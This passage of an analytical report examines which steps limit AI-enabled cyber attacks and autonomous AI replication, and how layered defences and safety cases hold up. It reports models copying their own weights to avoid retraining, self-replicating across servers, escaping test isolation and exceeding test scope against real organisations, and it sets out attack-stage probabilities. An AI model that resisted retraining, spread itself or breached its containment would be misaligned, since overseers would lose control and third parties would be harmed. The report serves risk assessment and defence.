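Forecasters also expect risk to rise less than proportionately with skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they would expect the chance of a human-caused outbreak to double if a repeat of the trial showed a fivefold uplift. This is consistent with motive and organisation also limiting attacks, but it means the forecasters do not expect those limits to cancel out the effect of better AI.

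Governments can make it harder for a secret group to acquire and combine laboratory skills, though they can hardly ration them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley favours export controls, which can force a programme to make do with mismatched equipment, and inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. In the Iraqi, Soviet and Aum Shinrikyo programmes, the prospect of an inspection or police activity could lead people to stop work for a time, move equipment or destroy material. Programmes lose time and practice through such interruptions, and an AI model may not be able to restore either.

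## Which step limits a cyber attack

An AI model can carry out much of a cyber attack itself because the attack takes place on computers, whereas a novice who gets laboratory advice from a model still has to do the work by hand. If a step stops attackers only because it takes skill, better models may soon remove that protection. Security analysts have long divided attacks into stages, but they disagree about which stage holds attackers back.

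### The kill chain

The best-known division comes from three employees of the defence company Lockheed Martin, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They were concerned with well-funded groups that spend years trying to steal secrets from the same organisations. The US military used the term "kill chain" for the steps from finding a target to striking it, and Hutchins and colleagues adapted the idea to intrusions:

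  1. Reconnaissance: the intruder chooses a target and learns about it.
  2. Weaponisation: the intruder prepares something malicious, such as a document.
  3. Delivery: it reaches the target.
  4. Exploitation: the malicious code runs.
  5. Installation: the intruder secures lasting access.
  6. Command and control: the compromised machine contacts the intruder's server, which lets the intruder direct it.
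  7. Actions on objectives: the intruder steals data or does damage.

An intruder has to complete every stage of an attack, so defenders can stop the attack by blocking any one stage. Hutchins and colleagues concluded that, contrary to conventional wisdom, intruders have "no inherent advantage" over defenders.

Hutchins and colleagues recommended spreading defences across the stages of an attack instead of spending the whole budget on the stage that is cheapest to block, because the same intruders come back after changing whatever failed. They illustrate this with three attempts by one group. In December, defenders block the delivery and discover that the group was exploiting a previously unknown flaw. In March, the group exploits the same flaw but changes its preparation and delivery, so the defences that worked in December fail and a safeguard at another stage stops the attempt. By June,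 the defenders have used what they learned to cover every stage from weaponisation to command and control.

New tools are expensive, so intruders reuse old ones across attempts, and defenders who recognise a single reused tool can stop an attack that is otherwise new. Safeguards at many stages force the intruder to change everything at once. This reasoning dates from a time when people had to write the tools, and it is weaker if an AI model can write new ones cheaply.

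Critics of the kill chain object that real intrusions skip and repeat stages. Someone who logs in with a stolen password may have nothing to deliver or install. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, describes an exercise in which its team took over one part of an organisation's network but could not get from there into the Windows systems. In a parallel effort, the team got into those systems by phishing, took full control of them and then entered a partner organisation's network. The defenders did not detect any of this during the first phase. CISA concluded that the organisation needed several layers of defence.

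The stages are also very broad. "Getting in" is necessary almost by definition, but there are many ways to do it. Suppose an intruder can try phishing or a software flaw, each with an independent 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%. If defenders block phishing completely, the intruder still has a 30% chance. Governments had the same problem when they guarded official border crossings and Jemaah Islamiyah crossed elsewhere.

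### Google's search for costly stages

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, examines at which stages of an attack AI would save attackers the most work. It draws on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyber attacks and on records from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, that break past attacks into stages and give their timelines.

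The researchers sorted attacks into seven broad types, including phishing, malware and denial of service (overloading a website so that nobody can use it). For each type, they looked for stages that took people a lot of effort and that AI could automate or simplify. A model that writes better phishing emails may change little if attackers could already write adequate ones with little effort. The researchers built 50 test challenges covering different stages, and concluded that the models of early 2025 were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough capabilities on their own.

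That conclusion is now only of historical interest, but the method is still useful. It identifies rate-limiting steps, which help a developer decide what to test, but it doesn't identify chokepoints. The data also describe human attackers and the AI models they had at the time. A model may need only an hour for a stage that takes a person three weeks, and it may get stuck on something a person finds trivial.

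### Early or late in the intrusion

More recent work gives conflicting answers about which stage limits an attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two studies. Barrett and colleagues studied ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files or steal data and demand payment, and expected AI to help most near the start, with getting in and running malicious code. Folkerts and colleagues tested AI agents on a simulated company network and found the bottlenecks near the end, in moving between machines and getting data out.

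Anterola and colleagues took their figures for each stage from Barrett's scenario of a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business:

| Stage | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Learning about the target | 100% |
| Getting in | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining greater privileges | 70% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% |
| Collecting data | 90% |
| Getting the data out | 85% |
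| Causing harm or collecting money | 80% |
| Whole attack | 8.4% |

They then varied the chance of success at the two stages that Folkerts and colleagues had found difficult. With a 50% to 80% chance of moving between machines and a 70% to 95% chance of getting data out, the whole attack has about a 5% to 12% chance of success.

By the same figures, the attack would succeed 28% of the time if AI made both early stages certain to succeed, but only 15% of the time if it made both late stages certain. This favours Barrett's answer but is not independent support for it, because the probabilities come from Barrett's own scenario.

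The two studies may be compatible. Barrett and colleagues asked where AI would help most, while Folkerts and colleagues observed where AI agents got stuck. An agent that gets stuck late has presumably managed the earlier stages, so both findings could be true of the same model. The studies also looked at different attacks. Tests on the simulated network could not have shown that gaining access is a bottleneck, because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which built the network, starts its tests after the attacker already has access.

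The gap between the 8.4% and what models have achieved on that network is larger. Anterola and colleagues estimate from AISI's tests that one April 2026 model could complete the whole attack 60% of the time, about seven times the 8.4%, and they leave the discrepancy as an open question. It arises partly because the models did not have to break into the network. Removing that stage raises the 8.4% to 14%, which still leaves about a fourfold difference. The network also had no defenders watching it, which may explain much of the rest.

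### Thresholds tied to one stage

This uncertainty matters for developers' safety thresholds because a model can become much more dangerous without reaching a threshold based on a test of one stage. On the figures above, improvement in the two late stages alone could raise an attacker's chance of success from 5% to 12%, even if the model did no better on a test of getting in.

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold does not depend entirely on one stage of an attack. A model meets it if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish. Google's threshold depends on the result, namely whether a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional harm. Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold when Anterola and colleagues compared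 the three companies in July 2026.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum standard based on the whole attack. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model could complete AISI's simulated attack at all within a fixed computing budget. The budget matters because models get further when they can work for longer, and AISI had found no point at which more time stopped helping.

The rule is also meant to stop one lucky run from deciding the matter, so it requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the model's success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval it uses, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. Requiring a lower end above 5% would work better, since a model would then need three successes in ten attempts.

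A pass-or-fail test of the whole attack gives no warning until no barrier remains, and Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons has the same limitation. Developers could get earlier warning by counting the steps a model completes. On AISI's 32-step network, the best models averaged 11 steps in November 2025 and 16 in February 2026, before any model had completed all 32.

Success at the hard stages may also be a poor guide to the total damage from cyber crime. Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attacks by their chance of success and the harm from each one. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. Almost $50 billion of this would come from phishing, email fraud, common malware and simple ransomware, which need little of the skill that the hardest tests measure. These figures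 are rough illustrations, and the split between types of attack is assumed. They still show why a developer needs to specify which harm a threshold is for, since the number of attempts may limit mass fraud, while an attack on a power grid may depend on a few very difficult stages.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI's 2026 tests show how quickly a bottleneck can disappear. Its 32-step simulated attack, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial system. A later version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

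These networks were easy targets in some respects. AISI had built weaknesses into them, nobody was defending them, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

Its next major test, Zero Energy, was much harder. AISI spent five months building it with a security company, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. The network followed many recommended security practices and had no deliberate way in. On 1 December, AISI published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The figures below are those that Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports:

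| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the test to "hold for a lot longer". At $168 a run, someone with $10,000 could attack about 60 such networks.

The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. The kill chain argument made by Hutchins and colleagues depends on intruders reusing tools to save money. If a model can build new tools and still keep the attack cheap, defenders will have fewer familiar signs to look for.

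The test left some barriers unexamined. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which ordinary users would face. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and nobody was trying to detect or remove them. Zero Energy is strong evidence that finding a path through a carefully built network no longer stops the best models, but much weaker evidence about whether they can get in from outside or stay hidden. Either of those may now be the limiting stage.

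Progress has also been uneven within a single stage. Anterola and colleagues report that the research group Epoch AI reviewed Mythos Preview and found it about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but its advantage in finding them was less clear. A developer who treated "finding and exploiting flaws" as one ability could have missed this difference.

Finding flaws may not have remained the slower step for long. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra, on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Sol's success rate was 14% on easy tasks and 17% on hard ones, while Astra's was 63% and 39%. Neither model solved any tasks in the most difficult group. On a separate test of whole attacks, the average success rate was 27% for Sol and 59% for Astra. Because the newer model was better at both, it is risky to base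 a safety case on whichever ability is currently weaker.

### Giving defenders a head start

Developers can respond by controlling who uses their strongest models. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. In August, OpenAI began offering vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Many defenders had complained that ordinary models refused to help them because a request to test a system's security can look like a request to attack it.

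This policy treats access to the model as the step to control. Anterola and colleagues estimate that a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them to bring the added harm from a model like Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year. They suppose that checks on customers could reduce access to 0.1% for low-skilled criminals but only to 9% for the most capable state hackers, who can pose as legitimate customers. Nobody has measured these percentages, but it is plausible that the control would work least well against the attackers most able to cause a catastrophe.

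Attackers can also use a weaker model, so restricting the best one does little about attacks that don't need it. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026), Martin reports that the NCSC has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributes much of the increase to widely available attack software, designed for authorised security tests, combined with cheap open models or access to commercial models through illegal resellers. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses.

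Restricted access gives defenders of harder targets more time. AISI found in 2025 that models with publicly available weights were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cyber tests, and the gap later narrowed. It warned that this did not show how soon they would match the jump Mythos Preview had made. If they catch up in six months, defenders have six months to fix what they can, and the delay does not help with flaws they find but leave unfixed.

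### When patching is the slow step

AI has made it much faster to find software flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that Linux developers had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Horne expected more attacks because AI could now find and exploit old weaknesses on a huge scale, not because it had invented new kinds of attack.

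A software fix doesn't protect a system until someone installs it. Suppose a company can test and install 50 fixes a month and normally receives 40. If AI raises the number it receives to 200, the company falls behind by 150 a month and has a backlog of 900 after half a year, even though the software makers have supplied every fix. Bundling many fixes into one update would help, but a large update is more likely to break something.

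On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found the flaws in audits with the help of OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before website owners could install the fixes. According to TechTarget, the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the release, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK reported no known mass attacks.

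AI had helped defenders find these flaws first, so discovery did not hold them back, but they still had to get the fix onto a vast number of sites run by different people. No mass attacks are known, which is encouraging, but we can't tell from this whether owners were quick enough or attackers were slower than people had feared. Limiting access worked as a stopgap for organisations that could turn visitors away, but a hospital might not be able to do that with its booking system.

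Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He began with security researcher Halvar Flake's saying that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' are political. An attacker whose AI agent crashes a machine can try another. A company that lets an agent change its payment system may stop its customers from paying, so it needs tests, approval and someone to take responsibility, and better models do not remove the delays these cause.

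Whether defenders' bottlenecks now matter more than attackers' depends on the target. They probably do for organisations with old, unfixed weaknesses, because the NCSC says the tools used in recent attacks gave typical attackers no new ability. Slowness to fix those weaknesses leaves the organisations exposed. For a well-run network, Zero Energy suggests that attackers' lack of skill protects it much less than it did in April, but active monitoring may still stop an attack that good design does not. Attackers who want money also have to collect it, and AI does not remove the payment controls that hurt online sellers of counterfeit goods.

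The record so far is short and hard to interpret. In September and early November, officials had not seen attacks rise in line with the number of flaws that software makers were fixing. By late November, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. Both observations can be true, since some attackers may have used AI for attacks they would otherwise have carried out without it. Attackers may also need time to adopt new tools, so a few quiet months are weak evidence that defenders are keeping up.

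After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A system that outsiders cannot reach still needs fixes, but delays are less dangerous, and the system is also protected against flaws that nobody has found yet. Reducing exposure does not stop an employee with access or an intruder who has got in through another machine, so the organisation still has to monitor activity inside its network.

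## AI systems that replicate or leave containment

In most cyber attacks, a person picks the target, even if an AI model does much of the work, but the adaptive attacker could also be the AI system itself. The main worry is autonomous replication, which *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines as an AI agent deploying a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. A complete copy includes the model's weights and the software that runs the model and lets it act. Some researchers use the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" because a system that spread would also have to cope with new obstacles, such as people trying to shut it down.

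*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, points out that some systems might replicate widely while remaining far from able to cause large-scale harm. The fear is that a more dangerous system would spread the same way and nobody could then switch it off.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two pathways. An AI system might start copying itself on its own initiative, or a person might release one and tell it to spread. Only the first pathway requires a tendency to replicate. Training models not to copy themselves leaves the second open, because anyone who has a model's weights can remove that training.

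There is some evidence of such a tendency, but only under special conditions. In one experiment cited by Air and colleagues, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. By late 2025, AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests.

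### METR's threat model and RepliBench

In 2024 METR described "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a distinct kind of threat. Such agents would have to obtain computing power, copy themselves onto it and keep running while people tried to remove them. There may be several ways to complete each of these necessary steps. For example, an agent could rent computing power or take over someone else's machines.

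UK AISI's RepliBench (2025) tests the skills separately, with 20 groups of tasks that cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto it and persisting there. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 groups over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at replicating and persisting.

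These scores are hard to convert into a chance of replicating. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups. A model with a 7% chance per attempt would meet that standard if the attempts were independent, but a real system's first failure might alert someone. The stages also have to work in sequence, so a system with a 60% chance at each of four independent stages would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI says that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try.

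Companies have made replication less central to their safety rules. Anthropic's policy originally required stricter safeguards once a model could replicate autonomously. Air and colleagues report that the company reduced this capability to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI no longer uses replication to decide whether it can release a model. The companies may have judged other capabilities more urgent, but they made these changes while scores on the component skills of replication were rising fast.

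### How the weakest steps have changed

Replicating onto new machines, one of the two weak areas in 2025, has since become much easier for AI models. Air and colleagues, who work at Palisade Research, told models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working AI model there. They published these results in May 2026:

| Model | Released | Broke into the server | Also copied the weights | Also got the copy working |
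|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% | 97% | 81% |

The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. The models had little trouble breaking into this easy target, but Opus 4 usually failed to copy the weights, and Opus 4.5 usually failed to get the copy working. Opus 4.6 usually did both. The main obstacle thus changed and then nearly disappeared within nine months. OpenAI's models also improved, from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4.

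The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen, whose weights are public, instead of copying themselves. Some Qwen models could copy themselves, and the best succeeded in 33% of runs. In a separate demonstration, a Qwen model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. Each new copy attacked the next machine without human help, and the whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

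The servers had none of the defences a real company would normally have, and the researchers told the models which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable servers would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. Their tests are not directly comparable with RepliBench, but they show that a model can now combine several steps that AISI had scored separately.

There is much less evidence about persistence, the other weak area. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) said in February that researchers had demonstrated persistence only in certain laboratory settings. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes one such setting, in which an automated process keeps scaling down the services that an agent is supposed to maintain. This is quite different from a security team hunting for copies.

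Whether copies persist depends partly on how quickly they replicate and how quickly defenders remove them. Their number grows only if each copy makes more than one other, on average, before it is removed. In one version of Palisade's test, where each copy had to launch the next attack itself, Qwen models succeeded about 6% of the time. A copy would need about 17 attempts to replace itself at that rate, but two would be enough at Opus 4.6's 81% success rate. Each successful replication in the tests took 30 to 60 minutes. If every attempt took an hour, defenders would have about 17 hours to remove a copy before it replaced itself in the first case, and less than two in the second. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. Real targets would be harder to break into, which would give defenders more time.

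### Four candidates for the step to guard

Defenders could try to guard a model's weights, computing power, the identity checks of cloud providers, or money. None of these clearly satisfies all three of necessity, control and persistence:

| Step | Is it necessary? | Can defenders control it? | Will it stay that way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting model weights | Yes, but another model's may do | Only before their release or theft | Public models are catching up |
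| Getting computing power | Yes | Mainly in data centres | Capable models need less hardware |
| Passing a cloud provider's checks | Only to rent openly | Yes, where providers check | Models may learn to pass |
| Getting money | Only to buy what the system needs | Partly, through payment firms | Running costs are already low |

Model weights seem to be the best candidate for a chokepoint while only the developer has them. The developer can guard its own servers, and a system that cannot obtain its weights cannot fully copy itself. But an escaped agent could install a different model, as Opus 4.6 did in the tests, and the result might still be dangerous.

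Control over weights is also hard to regain. If a company has shared them with only a few others, the authorities might be able to stop them from spreading, but *The Closing Window* warns that it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy. Once a company has published them, nobody can recall them. In 2025, AISI estimated that the best public models were four to eight months behind the best private ones, so protecting the best weights may delay public access to a given ability by less than a year.

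Computing power is the resource a self-replicating AI system most clearly needs, because every copy has to run on hardware. If copies could run only in data centres, governments would have a limited number of owners to regulate. Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, tested whether cheaper hardware would be enough in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026). They found that a fairly small model could get an AI model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware.

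*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) also describes a larger model running across 15 television boxes, which cost about $55 each, or $825 in all. The model produced only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). At that speed, a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. Cheap devices are therefore a poor substitute for a data centre when the work is urgent, but a system that could wait might still use them.

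In another experiment, Zhou and Freeman tested whether models could spread through eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger model with public weights, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models managed individual steps but could not combine them. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate.

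Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". The researchers had told the programs to spread, and the target machines required no login. The model directing the copying also ran on a separate server, because the simulated devices were too small for it. Defenders who found that server could have stopped the whole operation. The results are therefore weak evidence that household devices could support an independent, spreading system today, though they are better evidence against assuming that every copy will need a data centre.

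Even if small models can spread, controlling data centres would still limit what escaped systems could do. The most capable models need far more hardware than a television box has, and would run very slowly, if at all, on a scattered network. A government might therefore treat large data centres as a chokepoint for the most powerful systems, while accepting that it cannot control every machine that could run a weaker one.

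Identity checks could stop an AI system from renting computing power in its own name. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models could not reliably pass the checks needed to access cloud computing. This is compatible with AISI's finding that obtaining computing power was one of the models' strengths, because AISI was comparing skills on simplified tasks, and a model's best skill can still be unreliable in practice. Neither result shows how the models of late 2026 would do.

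Cloud providers can make these checks stricter, and knowing who their customers are also helps with other safeguards. But the checks don't stop an AI system from using machines it has taken over.

An AI agent can avoid relying on money more easily than it first appears. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines a self-sustaining agent as one that can acquire and spend enough resources to keep running without a fixed human sponsor. Those resources can be funds, computing credits or services. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) treats a cryptocurrency wallet as optional for an agent that nobody can shut down.

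An agent may not need to earn much to cover its costs. Air and colleagues say the single chip their smaller Qwen models used rents for $1–2 an hour, or roughly $720 to $1,440 a month. A system that earned twice that could pay for a second copy. Payment firms could freeze its accounts, as they did with sellers of counterfeit software, but they would have to distinguish it from legitimate agents. AISI found that new tools connecting AI agents to financial services increasingly let the agents make transactions themselves.

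All four steps are easier to guard before an AI system has spread, when the developer may need to secure only the place where it runs. Afterwards, as Air and colleagues point out, defenders have to disable every copy. One overlooked machine can then undo the rest of their work.

### DeepMind's necessary-capability argument

A developer can also argue that a model lacks an ability it would need to cause harm. In 2025 Google DeepMind made this argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument has two parts:

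  1. A misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend) needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. Stealth means acting covertly as well as the most skilled humans can, and situational awareness means understanding its own circumstances.
  2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If the first part is true, DeepMind needs to show only that the model lacks one ability, which is much easier than proving that its goals are good. DeepMind's evidence for the second part came from tests on simplified tasks.

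The external review of April 2026 also tested the first part. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised DeepMind for arguing clearly and publishing the tests, but found several pathways that its argument did not cover.

In some of these pathways, safeguards first weaken gradually. A model might undermine them deliberately, or employees might come to rely on AI so heavily that they stop checking its work properly. A later model could then exploit the weakness. Testing the first model for stealth would not rule this out, because the first model need not cause the severe harm itself, and employees' over-reliance requires no deception.

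The reviewers also looked for cases of severe harm that had required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single change had passed through ordinary controls, without anyone hiding it, into a system where mistakes were very costly.

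The accidents cast doubt on part of DeepMind's safety case, even though the case concerns misaligned AI rather than accidents. The case rests on the assumption that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and DeepMind infers from this that an AI system would need exceptional stealth to do so. CrowdStrike is the better counter-example because the reviewers counted losses above $1 billion as severe harm, and Knight Capital lost less than half that. Neither accident came close to a catastrophe for humanity, so DeepMind's claim might still hold for much larger harms.

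More testing of the model cannot resolve doubt about whether severe harm requires both abilities. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure that the model lacks one of the abilities but only 80% sure that severe harm requires both. If these judgements are independent, there is a 76% chance that both are correct. Perfect tests of the model would raise this only to 80%.

The argument may also stop holding soon. The reviewers note that developers are working to improve some of the abilities it assumes models lack, because situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a model more useful. They wanted DeepMind to specify what observations would invalidate the safety case. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on Gemini's release or had published it only as research, which affects how much an error in it would matter.

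### Isolation failures in 2026

Developers test dangerous abilities in isolated environments, so that a model can attack a simulated network without reaching a real one. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which the isolation failed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth in September. In all four cases, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test.

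One outside partner had built all four tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the tests connected. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally limit its models' use in cyber attacks, to measure their full ability. This is standard in such tests, but it meant that containment depended mostly on isolation, which the configuration mistake had removed.

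Even without isolation, the models could have noticed that they were attacking real organisations and stopped. Anthropic blamed problems with both the models' alignment and its own operational security (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Correcting the configuration would therefore fix only part of what went wrong.

Other developers had similar failures. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Isolation can therefore fail even when nobody connects a test to the internet by mistake. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google also confirmed that their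 models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

In its own test of Claude Mythos 5, AISI deliberately gave the model internet access, so there was no isolation to fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. The cyber safeguards were off here too, so little except the model's own restraint could have prevented this. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests.

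Anthropic was slow to find its incidents. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but missed the fourth case, which dated from January. It found that case in August while assembling records for METR. It then ran an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan picked out, and found nothing else as serious. Such a thorough search is reassuring about how often these incidents had happened, but seven months is a long delay when Palisade's models could set up a new copy within an hour.

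None of these incidents involved sustained replication. Defense One (2026) reported that in the first three Anthropic disclosed, the models kept working on the tasks it had set and did not deliberately try to leave their environments. An AI system trying to spread would also have had to find somewhere to run and stay there after people noticed it. The incidents provide good evidence that isolation can fail, but little about how hard those later steps would be.

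## What layers of defence add

Three protections should have kept Claude models out of real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests: the safeguards that normally limit cyber attacks, the isolation of the test network, and the models' own restraint. Together they formed a layered defence, with safeguards at different steps so that one failure would not decide the outcome. All three failed, and Anthropic's false belief that the tests were isolated connected the failures. That belief had made it seem safe to switch off the cyber safeguards. The models' instructions were based on the same belief, which gave the models less reason to hold back.

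When a chokepoint turns out to be avoidable, defenders usually add layers. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail for separate reasons and on what happens to the attackers they stop.

### Slices with holes

The psychologist James Reason compared layered defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but when a hazard gets through one slice, the next usually stops it. An accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. Some holes are active failures, Reason's term for mistakes people make at the time, such as a nurse misreading a label. Others are latent conditions, which come from earlier decisions about design, staffing or training and may go unnoticed for years.

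James Reason's Swiss cheese model was meant to explain accidents, in which holes in the layers of defence line up by chance, whereas an adaptive adversary looks for the holes. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that guards at nuclear sites also have to stay alert for attacks that almost never happen.

### When layers fail together

Suppose an attacker must get past three layers, each of which misses 20% of attempts. If the misses are independent, 0.8% of attempts (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get through all three. Three mediocre safeguards then work as well as one that stops 99.2% of attempts, which might be much harder to build.

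Now suppose that half of each layer's misses have the same cause. For example, an AI company's filter, a DNA company's software and a laboratory's safety review might all rely on the same list of dangerous organisms, so a design that resembled nothing on the list would pass all three. The shared cause lets through 10% of attempts and the remaining misses add only about 0.1%, so about 10% succeed, more than twelve times as many as before. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail for the same reason.

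A fourth layer that relied on the same list would leave the figure at about 10%. A layer that missed half of all attempts, but for unrelated reasons, would cut it to about 5%. Defenders who compared the two only by their individual miss rates could easily choose the wrong one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes technical safeguards in AI systems from societal ones outside them, such as supply chain security. A technical safeguard and a societal one are less likely to fail for the same reason than two filters on the same model are.

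### What happens after a failed attempt

An attacker who can make 20 independent attempts, each with a 0.8% chance, has about a 15% chance of succeeding at least once. With unlimited attempts, success is only a matter of time. But suppose that each failure carries a 50% chance of capture. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding, P, is then the chance of succeeding at once plus the chance of failing, staying free and succeeding later:

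P = 0.008 + 0.992 × 0.5 × P

This gives P = 0.008 / 0.504, or about 1.6%. The table compares this with the effect of adding a fourth independent barrier that also misses 20% of attempts.

| Attempts | Three barriers | Four barriers | Three barriers and a 50% chance of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.16% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 15% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 55% | 15% | 1.6% |
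| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 1.6% |

The fourth barrier works better than capture unless the attacker will try about ten times or more. Against a single attempt, the prospect of capture helps only if it deters the attacker.

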